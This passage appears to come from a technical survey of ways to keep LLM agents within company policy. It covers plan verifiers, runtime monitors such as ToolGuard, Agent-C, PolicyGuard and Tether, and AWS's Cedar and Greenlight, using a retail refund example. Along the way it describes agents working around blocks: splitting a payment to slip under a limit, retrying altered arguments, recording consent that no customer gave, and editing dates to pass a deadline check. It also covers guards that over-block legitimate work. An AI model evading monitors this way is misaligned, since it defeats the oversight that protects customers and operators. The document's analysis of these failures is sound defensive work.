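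These percentages are rough, because the program that matched actions to steps agreed only weakly with human annotators, who agreed just as weakly with each other. Skipping a step also does not always breach policy, as it would if the step were the manager's approval rather than a redundant lookup.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 runs by coding agents whose instructions set out a plan for fixing a bug: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it, then test the patch. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and helped the agents fix more bugs. SOTERIA similarly shows the agent a flowchart of the remaining steps and deletes branches as results come in.

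Liu and colleagues also found that a plan with an important step missing was worse than no plan. Formal verification does not protect against this, because a plan can follow every rule and still be a poor way to do the job. An agent that trusts such a plan may do worse than an agent without one.

A company can prevent an agent from deviating from its plan by using SOTERIA's strict mode, which runs only fully verified plans and allows only the calls that the plan permits at its current stage. However, this can block harmless actions. If a customer asks to cancel one reservation and also wants the details of another, strict mode blocks the lookup because the plan does not include it. The published results come from the looser mode, so it is unclear how many tasks an agent would complete in strict mode. For a refund agent, a sensible compromise would be to allow lookups freely but allow payments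 only when a verified plan includes them.

The experiment also did not test SOTERIA's monitor without a plan, so the ablation cannot show how much the plan adds to what the monitor would achieve alone. The nearest substitute is the rival rule-based monitor, which used the same rules translated into its own format. It let eight violations through with GPT-5.4-mini and 14 with Gemini, so it is evidently weaker than SOTERIA's monitor.

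### What "no violations" means here

The monitor enforces the same formulas that He and colleagues used to count violations. If the monitor works as designed, the count must be zero, even if the agents broke the airline's actual policy. While auditing the results, He and colleagues also corrected some wrong formulas and added missing ones, so the standard was not fixed in advance.

Comparing SOTERIA's formulas with the policy text reveals several gaps. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) quotes the airline's cancellation clause, under which a customer with travel insurance may cancel if "the reason for cancellation is covered by insurance". SOTERIA's formula requires only that the customer have insurance. An insured customer who has changed her mind could therefore cancel, and the run would count as fully compliant. One of the sample plans that He and colleagues print does check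 the reason, so that plan is stricter than the formula used to check it.

The formula for compensation has a similar flaw. The airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula accepts either amount as long as the flight was cancelled or delayed, so a passenger could receive $100 for a delay. The policy also requires the customer's explicit consent to a change, but no formula includes this requirement, since consent appears in the conversation and not in the tool calls.

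An example from He and colleagues shows how hard it can be to say what the policy forbids. An unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, because the airline lets business customers cancel. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit, but the clauses quoted in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* allow any reservation to change cabin and allow business flights to be cancelled. The run received full credit on the benchmark, and none of the 24 formulas forbids the upgrade. The agent did break a different rule, because it never checked for flown flights.

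The benchmark's own test of task completion does not use the formulas, so these gaps do not affect it. The rise in airline tasks completed by Opus, from 64% to 88%, is therefore more independent evidence than the absence of violations, although it measures completion rather than compliance.

### What a plan adds to a monitor

Checking plans is useful even if the monitor prevents all the violations, because no monitor can enforce duties such as R3 by refusing calls. On Toolathlon, for example, an agent that writes a file must afterwards read it back to check the contents. A monitor has no reason to refuse the write, but the plan verifier can reject any plan that writes a file without later reading it back. The agent may still forget this step during execution, so SOTERIA also checks for unfinished duties at the end of the task, but the agent at least has the step listed in its plan beforehand.

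Checking the whole plan in advance also helps with actions that are hard to reverse. Suppose a customer wants to return a machine and buy a more expensive one, and the agent places the new order first. If the manager then refuses the refund, the customer has two machines. A monitor would allow the order because no rule forbids it. A plan with a branch for each of the manager's answers shows the problem before the agent acts, but the verifier will reject the plan only if the retailer has a rule against that outcome.

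A verified plan also helps after a guard blocks an action, because the agent can return to the next step in the plan. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a guard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most set-ups the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. They call this the "verifier tax" and note that the finding rests on a single study. Having a plan to return to may account for some of SOTERIA's higher success rates, but we can't tell how much without a test of its monitor alone.

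### Exceptions, compensation and deadlines

SOTERIA's formulas have no priorities, so a policy author has to write each exception into the rule as an "or". For example, the airline's formula allows a cancellation if the booking was made within the past 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, or the passenger has a business ticket or insurance. R2 and R3 would become "every refund follows a lookup of the same order that shows either a request within 30 days or a confirmed fault". This works for a short policy, but hand-written exceptions bring maintenance problems.

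Without priorities, no plan can pass while R3 and R5 conflict. After its last retry, SOTERIA would let the agent start with a partly verified plan, and the monitor would block the payment. This would protect the money but leave the customer waiting for it, so the case should go to a person when verification fails.

Even that needs careful wording, because the verifier tests the formulas at every ending, including those where the agent gives up or hands over the case. If the formula for R3 were "a faulty order leads to a payment", the verifier would reject a plan that transfers the case to a manager. The formula would have to be "a faulty order leads to a payment or a transfer".

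He and colleagues list four airline rules under "compensation", but these concern vouchers for customers whose flights were late or cancelled. None of their 98 formulas describes a duty that arises because the agent broke another rule. The language could express part of R4 as "every late payment is followed by a €20 credit", but it cannot mark the result as a repaired breach. A plan to pay late and add the credit would therefore look the same as a plan to pay on time.

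The formulas also cannot measure elapsed time, although they can use a number of hours that a tool has calculated. If the agent asks the manager for approval on day 2 and the manager has not answered by day 14, the retailer is breaching R4 even though the agent is still following its plan.

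## Checking each action just before it runs

In He and colleagues' airline tests, agents with verified plans kept breaking rules until the researchers added a monitor. A monitor checks each tool call before it runs, so an agent that ignores its plan still cannot make a forbidden call. Most monitors don't need a plan, which makes them easier to add to an existing agent.

### From a proposed call to a verdict

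When the agent proposes a tool call, a monitor goes through five steps:

1. It intercepts the call before the tool receives it.
2. It adds the call to the history of earlier calls and results. This gives the trace as it would stand if the call ran.
3. It looks up any other facts that the rules need, such as whether the account is under fraud review.
4. It evaluates the formal rules on the extended trace.
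5. If the trace breaks no rule, the monitor passes the call on and records the result. Otherwise, it discards the call and gives the agent a reason.

Suppose the refund agent has looked up the order for the coffee machine and confirmed the fault, and now proposes to pay €620. The automaton for R1 is still in its "waiting" state, and the payment would move it to "broken". The monitor therefore discards the call and returns a message that the order needs a manager's approval. The agent asks the manager, she approves, and the automaton moves to "cleared". When the agent proposes the payment again, the monitor finds no fraud review on the account and allows the call.

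This takes much less computation than checking a plan, because the monitor follows a single trace instead of searching through possible ones. For a rule like R1, each new call moves the automaton by one step.

Now suppose the agent never proposes the payment. It tells the customer that somebody will be in touch and ends the conversation, so the monitor has no payment call to check. Two weeks after her request, the retailer is in breach of R4, even though every call the agent made was allowed.

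### Safety rules and liveness rules

Computer scientists distinguish safety rules, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness rules, which require that something eventually does happen. A trace that breaks a safety rule does so at a definite step, and nothing later can undo the breach. Some continuation of a trace could still satisfy a liveness rule, whatever has happened so far.

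R1, R2 and R5 are safety rules. R3 is a liveness rule if it has no deadline, because a retailer that has not refunded a faulty machine could still do so tomorrow. R4's deadline strictly speaking turns the duty into a safety rule, because the breach then happens at a definite moment, the end of day 14. In practice, though, a monitor can enforce a rule by blocking only if the breach would be a call that it can refuse, and here the passing of time causes the breach.

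Designers have partial remedies for the other rules. A monitor can treat the end of the conversation as another action and flag it if a duty is still outstanding. JevAct, the system in *Think Before You Act* (2026), checks for such premature endings as well as bad tool calls. A timer can alert a person shortly before a deadline. Both remedies give the retailer a chance to pay the customer in time, though neither makes the payment itself.

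### Asking a solver about each call

*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, March 2026) describes a monitor built around the SMT solver Z3. A domain expert, with help from a language model, translates the policy into logical constraints. For each tool, the expert also lists the facts the solver needs and states the condition that must hold before the call. When the agent proposes a call, a language model extracts those facts from the conversation and the call's arguments.

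For R1, the constraint might be

*allowed* → (*amount* ≤ 500 ∨ *approved*).

If the model extracts an amount of €620 and no approval, the monitor adds *allowed* and checks whether all the statements can be true together. They cannot, so it blocks the payment. It also sends the agent a smallest set of statements that contradict each other, which here would point to the missing approval. The agent may revise its plan up to three times before it has to return to the customer.

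This method can let through an action that breaks the policy when facts are missing. The solver looks for some way to make every statement true, and it may give any value to an unspecified fact. If the model fails to record whether the manager approved a payment, the solver can set *approved* to true and the payment passes. The expert's list of required facts reduces this risk. A stricter monitor would block the call unless the solver proved that the payment could not break the policy given the known facts. SOTERIA's plan verifier takes this stricter approach.

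Incomplete constraints cause a similar problem. In one automatic translation that Winston and colleagues tried, the constraints allowed cancellations within 24 hours of booking but did not forbid later ones. The solver let the later cancellations through, and the researchers had to tighten the rules by hand.

The finished monitor was tested on the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and four runs per task. Without the monitor, about half of the agent's calls that changed data were invalid. With it, the share fell to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct changes. Overall task success improved slightly and became more consistent. When success required passing all four attempts instead of one, the success rate fell by 26% with the monitor and 40% without it.

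One likely cause of the 29% error rate is that the solver, though reliable, gets its facts from a language model (GPT-4o in this test). It can reason correctly from a wrong fact and still approve a bad call. Another likely cause is that Winston and colleagues seem to count a call as invalid if it differs from those the benchmark expects, so booking the wrong flight would count even if no policy forbids it.

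### ToolGuard's compiled checks

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, a system developed at IBM that turns a policy document into ordinary Python code, which runs before each tool call.

A language model reads the document and lists the clauses that apply to each tool, along with the passages they come from. It sets aside clauses that no program could check before the call and explains why, so that an expert can review them. For each remaining clause, it writes examples of requests that comply and requests that don't. Another stage turns these examples into tests, writes a guard for the clause, and repairs the code until it passes the tests or the attempts run out. An expert can correct the list of clauses and the code.

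A guard receives the tool call's arguments and the conversation so far, and it can use read-only tools. For example, it can check whether a flight has enough seats before booking. A separate function checks each policy clause, and the call runs only if every function accepts it.

When GPT-4.1 wrote the guards, they passed 82% of 61 hand-written tests when people had matched the clauses to the tools, and 75% when a model had. The researchers then put automatically generated guards in front of an agent on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The success rate on a single attempt rose from 45% to 68.5%, and the share of tasks in which all ten attempts succeeded rose from 22.7% to 50%. Prompting the agent to reconsider each action against the policy raised that share to only 27.3%.

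Because these 22 tasks all involve forbidden requests, they are a poor test of how often the guards block legitimate ones. Kang and colleagues later tested ToolGuard on all 50 airline tasks and found that it blocked between 71% and 79% of attempted changes, depending on the agent. Of the tasks that called for an action, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 50% on all four runs without ToolGuard and 19% with it. Sonnet rarely attempted forbidden changes even without the guards, so they had few violations to prevent and could easily lower its score by blocking legitimate changes.

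Kang and colleagues, who made that comparison, developed a rival system, PolicyGuard, and their comparison may understate what ToolGuard can do. They report that the guards they tested had no access to the conversation, although Zwerdling and colleagues' design gives guards that access. A guard without the conversation cannot confirm that a customer agreed to a change, which may explain some of the blocking.

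Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge that their guards cannot detect an agent that fails to call a tool when the policy requires it. ToolGuard could therefore enforce R1 but not R3.

### Agent-C's rules about order

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present, is designed for rules about the order of calls. Its main building blocks are *Before* and *After*. Each names two tool calls and the conditions that must link them. R1 could look like this:

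```
Before(pay(order=o, amount=a),
       state(refunded(o)) + a > 500,
       f: approve(order=p, limit=m),
       p == o && m >= state(refunded(o)) + a && output(f) == "yes")
```

In words, if a payment would bring the total refunded on an order above €500, the agent must already have requested and received approval for at least that total on the same order. The term *state(refunded(o))* is a lookup in the retailer's database just before the payment. With this lookup, the rule catches an agent that pays €310 twice, because the second payment brings the total to €620.

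Agent-C adds each proposed call to the trace and uses Z3 to check whether any continuation of that trace could satisfy all the rules. If none could, it discards the call. A payment without prior approval fails immediately because a later approval would not satisfy the rule. An unmet requirement under an *After* rule does not block a call, because the agent can still meet it later.

When the agent wants to finish, Agent-C checks whether the trace may end at that point. If a duty is still outstanding, the run ends with an error marker. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run with a normal ending complies with the rules. If the retailer wrote R3 as "after confirming a fault, pay", a run in which the agent confirmed a fault but did not pay would end with an error. The retailer could then pass the case to a person, but Agent-C would not force the agent to pay.

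If the model's weights are open, Agent-C can intervene while the model is still writing a call. It removes the rejected part and has the model generate an alternative. With closed models, it has to request a whole new call. On retail tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, replacing only the rejected part used an average of 359 output tokens per model call, compared with 600 for requesting a new call. It also raised the share of tasks completed from 36.5% to 42.1%.

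Kamath and colleagues wrote rules for the airline and retail policies in the original τ-bench. The last two columns below give the share of tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule.

| Model | Domain | Runs that obeyed all rules, no guard | Compliant success, no guard | Compliant success, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
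| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

Every run with Agent-C obeyed all the rules, but as with SOTERIA, the researchers scored runs against the same policy the monitor enforced. The improvement in compliant success is more informative, especially for Qwen, which more than doubled its score in both domains. The stronger models gained a few percentage points.

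The difference was larger when simulated customers tried to get the agent to break the rules. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 such cases for each domain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful action in 29% of the retail cases without a guard and in none of them with Agent-C.

All this made the agent slower. Tasks took Qwen3-32B an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 without it.

Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool that records customer consent in the trace, because the ordinary tool calls do not show whether a customer has consented to a change. The agent itself seems to decide when to call this tool. If so, the guarantee is weaker, because the agent can record consent that the customer never gave and the formal check will then pass.

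### AgentSpec, VeriGuard, VerAct and Tether

*AgentSpec* (2025) lets developers choose how the monitor responds. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an action to take. For example, a rule could ask the user to confirm financial transactions above a limit instead of refusing them. Kamath and colleagues encoded the same policies in AgentSpec to compare it with Agent-C. With Qwen3-32B, 84% of AgentSpec's retail runs obeyed every rule, compared with 100% of Agent-C's. On airline tasks, however, AgentSpec's compliant success rate was slightly higher, at 38.7% compared with 35.8%.

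According to Yu and colleagues, *VeriGuard* (2025) generates policy functions and uses a Python verifier to prove that each one meets a contract, repairing the code until the proof succeeds. These proofs are stronger than ToolGuard's tests, which cover only the cases somebody thought of. But a language model supplies the function's arguments at run time, so a proved function can still receive the wrong facts, a weakness VeriGuard shares with Winston and colleagues' solver.

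Nguyen found in *VerAct* that having language models verify their own actions reduced performance by 41%. Confusion about time accounted for 62.9% of the errors and arithmetic for 33.5%. In VerAct, the model proposes actions and a symbolic program verifies them. Over 28,080 runs with four models, this approach achieved 80.1% success with no constraint violations. The constraints include medication limits and financial thresholds, which suit a symbolic program well.

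*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents that can run arbitrary commands on a computer. A monitor can read the amount in a call to a payment tool, but it can tell little about what a script will do from the script's name. Tether therefore runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system, holds back its network requests, and records which files and addresses it touches. It applies the command's effects to the real system only if the policy permits them.

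Tether also labels data as it moves. In one example, Tether lets an agent upload a harmless report to an outside website. The agent then copies a confidential inventory into the report and tries to upload it again with the same command. Tether blocks the second upload because the report now carries the inventory's "sensitive" label. On two coding benchmarks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. Its scope excludes effects it cannot trace and attacks that break no data-flow rule. Its rules are also about security, so to enforce R1 the retailer would still need a monitor that can interpret approvals and refunds.

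### Language models as monitors

Clauses about what somebody said or offered are hard to express in any of these systems. For example, the airline policy requires agents to obtain explicit confirmation before a booking, but customers can confirm in many different ways. Kang and colleagues describe a published set of formal airline rules, written for another monitor, that relies on searching messages for keywords. The search fails if the customer uses different words.

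PolicyGuard gives a second language model the whole conversation and the policy each time the agent tries to change data. The model works through a checklist for the tool and either passes the call or blocks it. If it blocks the call, it sends the agent feedback on what is missing, such as an offer of travel insurance that the agent has not made.

The table gives the share of airline tasks that each agent passed on all four runs.

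| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

With PolicyGuard, all three agents passed every task that called for a refusal. On tasks that called for an action, Sonnet improved from 50% to 58% and the others stayed the same. A separate reviewer model seems to help. When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own calls using the same policy and checklist, it passed 50% of tasks overall.

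PolicyGuard cannot guarantee compliance. On tasks calling for an action, GPT 5.4 still skipped a required lookup before 29% of the changes it made under PolicyGuard, only slightly below the 34% without a guard. When customers in another test falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, GPT 5.4's score on refusal tasks fell from 100% to 87.5%. Such a claim would not affect a formal version of R1 that accepts approval only from the approval tool.

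The extra model also adds time and expense. On tasks that called for an action, PolicyGuard lengthened GPT 5.4's conversations by about four turns, from an average of 19. Using a smaller model as the verifier reduced the cost of each run by about 13%, but the overall score dropped from 58% to 52%.

PolicyGuard made almost no difference in telecom, where GPT 5.4's score went from 19% to 20%. Much of the telecom policy sets the order of steps for diagnosing a fault, and many of those steps are instructions to the customer. An agent can take the steps in the wrong order without attempting a change that would trigger the verifier.

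*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) addresses this by checking more often. Before the agent starts work, a language model turns each policy into a graph of steps. Each time the customer writes, a verifier model identifies which step each open request has reached and gives the agent its next instruction. GPT 5.4's telecom score rose to 61%, while its retail score barely changed. Its airline score was 62%, four points above PolicyGuard's.

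On a 40-task telecom test, GPT 5.4 passed 25% of tasks without help. Putting the graph in its prompt raised this to only 32.5%, while having the external verifier track its progress raised it to 67.5%.

PolicyGuide's guidance could help with R3, because "pay the refund" would appear as a step the agent has not yet completed. However, the verifier runs only when the customer writes or the agent attempts an unauthorized change. If the customer waits without writing, nothing triggers a check as the 14-day deadline approaches.

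PolicyGuide is also weaker than the other monitors at stopping an agent that retries a blocked action. It blocks the first unauthorized change after a customer's message, then stops blocking until the next message. If the agent immediately repeated a blocked payment, the payment would go through, even if the verifier had correctly judged it forbidden. The retailer should keep a strict formal block on its payment tool and use this kind of system only for guidance.

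Nguyen's results seem to contradict these, since his models were poor verifiers, but the tasks probably explain most of the difference. A solver is better at comparing dates and amounts, while a language model is better at recognizing that "yes, go ahead" is consent. JevAct uses executable checks for facts in the tools' data and a model's judgement for questions about the conversation. Across 11 agents, it gave consistent gains on telecom tasks but mixed results on airline tasks. If the retailer combined both methods, it would need to record which one approved each payment, because only the formal method comes with a guarantee.

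### What agents do after a block

Blocking a bad action doesn't solve the customer's problem. Whether the agent goes on to solve it depends partly on whether the monitor explains the block. Sankar and colleagues compared two versions of their monitor on five small Qwen models. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a monitor, 70.9% when the monitor explained each block, and 68.9% when it blocked without explanation. Only the drop for blocks without explanation was statistically significant. With explanations, the effect varied by model, from a gain of 4.4 percentage points to a loss of 6.5.

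Blocking can also raise task success. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes tools that carry out any correctly formatted call, even one the policy forbids, so an agent can appear to finish the job while leaving the database in a wrong state. Checking each call before it ran prevented some of these errors and significantly increased the number of tasks completed.

If a block is poorly explained, the agent may look for a way around the rule. With ToolGuard, the share of Sonnet's completed changes that came after a skipped lookup rose from 15% to 36%. Kang and colleagues suspect that agents changed the arguments until a guard accepted them. A refund agent that cannot pay €620 might try two payments of €310 instead. If the formal rule covers only single payments, the monitor will let both through, and this breach will be harder to notice than the agent's original honest mistake.

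The reply to a blocked payment should therefore include the missing step, such as "ask a manager to approve €620 on order 17", as well as the limit. The retailer should also cap the number of attempts and pass the case to a person when the agent reaches the cap. If the agent keeps retrying a blocked payment with slightly different amounts, that is a good reason to involve a person sooner.

### The facts a monitor needs

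A monitor that reads only the proposed call can enforce very little of the refund policy. "Pay €620 on order 17" is the same call before and after the manager's approval, so a monitor without the history must get one of the two cases wrong. Kang and colleagues found that 29 of 43 requirements in the airline policy depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results.

| Rule | What the monitor needs besides the call |
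|---|---|
| R1, approval | the manager's answer, and earlier refunds on the order |
| R2, 30 days | delivery and request dates, and any confirmed fault |
| R3, faulty goods | the inspection result, and a signal when the case closes |
| R4, 14 days and credit | the request date, a clock, and past payments and credits |
| R5, fraud review | the account's current status |

The retailer's systems should supply these facts directly where they can, so that the monitor does not depend on a language model to extract them. When several agents share a case, the monitor also needs a common history of their actions, or one agent could pay without any record of another's earlier payment.

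Facts can also change while the monitor is working. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process alters the tools' data during a run. This is unrealistic for R5, because the fraud team could open a review between the monitor's lookup and the payment. To catch such a change, the payment system itself must recheck the account's status in the same transaction as the payment.

### Rules covered and exceptions

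The systems differ in how much of a policy they encode and in what they do when two rules clash.

| Monitor | Policy content | Duties to act | Clashing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winston and colleagues' solver | airline clauses on tool use | no | exceptions written into the constraints |
| ToolGuard | airline clauses tied to a tool | no | every guard must accept |
| Agent-C | airline and retail clauses on tool use | error at the end if unmet | every rule must hold |
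| Tether | security rules for files, networks and privileges | no | any denial wins |
| PolicyGuard | full text of three policies, with checklists | no | the model decides |
| PolicyGuide | full text of three policies, with graphs | suggests the next step | the model decides |

None of these six uses priorities between rules. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) comes closest among recent monitors. Some of its policies require a person to approve certain tools, and if several of these policies match a call, the one with the highest priority applies. This determines which approval procedure to follow, but it does not let a duty such as R3 override a prohibition such as R2.

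Suppose the retailer encodes R2 and R3 separately and leaves out the exception for faulty goods. ToolGuard would block the late refund on the coffee machine under R2 and would not detect that the retailer had broken R3. Agent-C would also block the payment, but the run would end with an error because of the outstanding duty, so somebody could discover the clash. Sistla and colleagues prove that in Tether's policy language, adding a permissive rule can never undo a denial. This helps security because nobody can open a loophole by accident, but it also means the retailer would have to edit R2 instead of adding R3 as an exception.

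Software such as Neufeld and colleagues' translator could make that edit automatically from a stated priority. The monitor would then need the inspection result before it could decide on any late payment. If the result is not yet available, it is safer to hold the payment and request an inspection, with a deadline that still lets the retailer pay by day 14.

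## Checking the rules themselves with a solver

A monitor enforces whatever rules it has, including bad ones. If R2 lacks its exception for faulty goods, for example, the retailer may not find out until customers complain. An SMT solver can find R2's clash with R3 earlier because it can examine the rules without a plan or a proposed tool call. The result covers every plan an agent could write under those rules and stays valid until the rules or the tools change.

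### Querying the refund rules

Asking whether all the rules can be true together reveals very little. If a customer returns a working kettle on day 5 and the agent pays nothing, every rule holds, so the solver reports that the rules are consistent. To find a conflict, it has to look for facts under which the agent breaks a rule whether it pays or not. Paying breaks R1, R2 or R5 if

(*amount* > 500 ∧ ¬*approved*) ∨ *days* > 30 ∨ *under_review*,

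and not paying breaks R3 if

*faulty*.

The solver searches for values that make both formulas true, so nobody has to think of a counterexample first. It might return *amount* = 1, *approved* = false, *days* = 31, *faulty* = true, *under_review* = false. This is the coffee-machine problem again, with a faulty item that cost €1 and a request made one day after the limit.

Suppose the author adds the exception to R2, changing *days* > 30 to *days* > 30 ∧ ¬*faulty*. The next run can return a case with a faulty item and an account under review, where R3 and R5 conflict. If the author decides that R5 takes priority, a third run returns an unapproved refund of €501 on faulty goods, which R1 forbids and R3 requires. This conflict may be temporary, since the manager can still approve the refund, but the constraints describe a single moment and cannot distinguish temporary conflicts from permanent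 ones. The author could make R3 apply only after approval, which would also mean that a refusal ends the duty to pay. With that change, the solver finds no solution, which proves that no conflict of this kind remains for any amount or date.

A similar query finds pointless rules. Suppose another page of the handbook requires a manager's approval for refunds over €1,000. The solver looks for a payment that this rule forbids and R1 allows:

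*amount* > 1000 ∧ ¬*approved* ∧ ¬(*amount* > 500 ∧ ¬*approved*).

There is none, so deleting the rule would change nothing. The author should still ask why it is there, because whoever wrote it may have meant to require a director's approval.

The most useful query is whether a series of permitted calls can lead to a forbidden result. If the formal version of R1 covers only single payments, the agent may make payments of *x* and *y* without approval as long as each is at most €500. The retailer wants to prevent an unapproved total above €500, so it asks the solver for

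0 < *x* ≤ 500 ∧ 0 < *y* ≤ 500 ∧ *x* + *y* > 500.

The solver returns *x* = 500 and *y* = 1. The author can repair the rule by allowing an unapproved payment *x* only if *t* + *x* ≤ 500, where *t* is the running total. The total starts at zero, and no permitted payment can take it from €500 or less to more than €500. This proves that any number of unapproved payments will stay within the limit, whereas checking only two payments would not rule out a violation with three.

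Violations that combine different tools are harder to spot. Suppose the agent may also correct delivery dates, because couriers sometimes record the wrong day. It could then change the date on an order past the 30-day limit and pay a refund that R2 forbids. The solver can find this path only if the date tool's contract includes the change and the forbidden result refers to the true delivery date. If the forbidden result refers to the editable date field instead, the altered order looks like any other order within the limit.

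### From cloud permissions to Cedar

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, first used this kind of analysis on permissions for people and programs. A company that stores files in the cloud writes rules about who may read them, and one careless rule can open the files to the public. According to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026), IAM Access Analyzer uses automated reasoning to determine who can reach a company's resources. The query has the same form as the refund query, with an outsider's request in place of a forbidden payment. Possible outsiders include other AWS accounts and anonymous users, and customers can run the analysis before new permissions take effect. The tool also looks for redundant rules. For example, AWS's *IAM policy validation check reference* includes a suggestion for statements that are redundant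 because a condition contains a wildcard, a symbol that matches anything.

AWS later designed a language for permissions, Cedar, with this analysis in mind. A Cedar rule specifies who may take which action on which resource, and under what conditions. Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026), in *Prove It, Part 2*, describe how AWS applies it to agents in a product called AgentCore Policy. Every tool call passes through a gateway, which checks it against the Cedar rules before the tool runs. The retailer might start with these three:

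```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay_refund", resource)
when { context.total <= 500 || context.approved };

permit (principal, action == Action::"pay_refund", resource)
when { context.faulty };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay_refund", resource)
when { context.under_review };
```

The first is an attempt at R1, the second at R3 and the third at R5. Cedar denies a call unless some permit rule matches it, and a matching forbid rule always wins. If *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are the conditions of the permit rules and *F*₁ to *F*ₘ those of the forbid rules, the gateway allows a call exactly when

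(*P*₁ ∨ … ∨ *P*ₙ) ∧ ¬(*F*₁ ∨ … ∨ *F*ₘ).

The retailer might ask a solver to find a payment that this formula allows with *total* > 500 and *approved* false, and the solver would return a payment for a faulty item with a total of €501. One matching permit is enough to allow a payment, so the rule for faulty goods lets this one through without approval. The policy author can fix this by rewriting R1 as a forbid rule, which no later permit can override. Any limit that must always hold belongs in a forbid rule for the same reason.

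AgentCore Policy runs some checks before deployment. According to Buliani and colleagues, these look for rules that would allow every request of a given type, rules that would deny everything, and permits or forbids that apply to no requests. The faulty-goods permit fits none of these descriptions because it allows some payments but not others. The checks could also miss the clash between R2 and R3, because even if R2 forbids all payments after 30 days, the faulty-goods permit still works for earlier requests. The retailer therefore needs to ask its own questions about the results it wants to prevent.

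### What Cedar can express

Cedar denies requests by default, which meets the earlier requirement that a checker find a positive reason before it allows a payment. However, Cedar only evaluates requests. Its policies can permit or forbid an action but cannot require an agent to take one.

| Rule | In Cedar |
|---|---|
| R1, approval | yes, if the gateway receives the approval and the order's running total |
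| R2, 30 days | yes, with the exception for faulty goods written into the rule |
| R3, faulty goods | only as permission to pay |
| R4, 14 days and credit | only as permission to pay and to give the credit |
| R5, fraud review | yes, if the gateway receives the account's current status |

A Cedar rule could compare today's date with the deadline and forbid a late payment, but that would hurt a customer who is still owed her money. The €20 credit has the same problem as R3. Cedar can allow the credit, but nothing happens if the agent never gives it.

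Smaller restrictions affect how people write their rules. AWS's *Limitations* explains that Cedar has no floating-point numbers, so rule writers must use a decimal type with at most four decimal places. This is enough for euros and probably safer than floating-point arithmetic, which can round amounts unexpectedly. Cedar also lacks regular expressions, the usual notation for text patterns, and offers only simple wildcard matching. A rule could recognize an email address that ends in the retailer's domain, but the tool would have to check that a long reference number has the right format.

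### How AWS Greenlight works

AWS announced a more ambitious service, Greenlight, on 1 December 2026 and made it available as a preview. Pogorelec's account of it comes to six steps:

1. The company chooses which tools and network destinations its agent may reach. Greenlight denies all others.
2. The company selects source material, such as procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from it.
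3. Greenlight uses automated reasoning to flag rules that conflict and paths that lead to resources outside the agent's approved access.
4. Before accepting a proposed change, the company can see which scenarios and which recorded calls it would block.
5. Greenlight sends the approved rules to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. Both enforce the rules outside the agent, which cannot change or bypass them.
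6. Later, the company can supply records of recent activity, and Greenlight proposes updates for people to approve.

The replay in step 4, like Yu and colleagues' replays, can expose rules that are too strict but not rules that are too weak. The path search in step 3 could catch some weak rules, such as a limit on single payments that the agent can get around by splitting a refund.

Drafting rules from logs carries the same risk as extracting them from workflow diagrams. A habit that breaks R1, such as the retailer's fast track, can become a rule unless the reviewer notices it.

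Frank Dickson, an analyst at Dickson Research, points out in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) that AgentCore Policy and an open-source toolkit Microsoft released in April already enforced rules outside the agent. He sees three additions in Greenlight: a solver explores the possible orders of tool calls before the rules take effect, rules can depend on what has already happened in a task, and the service looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. An example would be permission to correct delivery dates combined with permission to pay refunds.

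The second addition matters for R1. With plain Cedar, other software has to record the manager's approval and pass it to the gateway with each payment call. A rule that can refer to earlier steps could check for the approval directly. Greenlight still works by blocking calls, so it cannot make an agent pay under R3.

### What the proofs assume

AWS argues that tests cover only the situations people think of, while a proof covers them all. A solver checks every scenario that its model represents, but it can miss anything the model leaves out. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports the argument as meaning that a policy shown to hold in one scenario can be trusted in any other, which is misleading because a solver does not generalize from one scenario.

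Dickson credits AWS with being frank about this in its documentation, which lists the assumptions behind each kind of result, including how numbers are rounded and which checks can end without an answer. Several of the limits he describes would affect the refund rules:

- The analysis assumes that tools accurately report what they did. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof does not cover the mistake.
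- Greenlight does not know who is a manager unless a rule or a tool call supplies that information. An approval from a clerk could therefore satisfy a carelessly written R1.
- A rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover another. If the fraud team records an account number with spaces and the payment tool omits them, R5 may not match.
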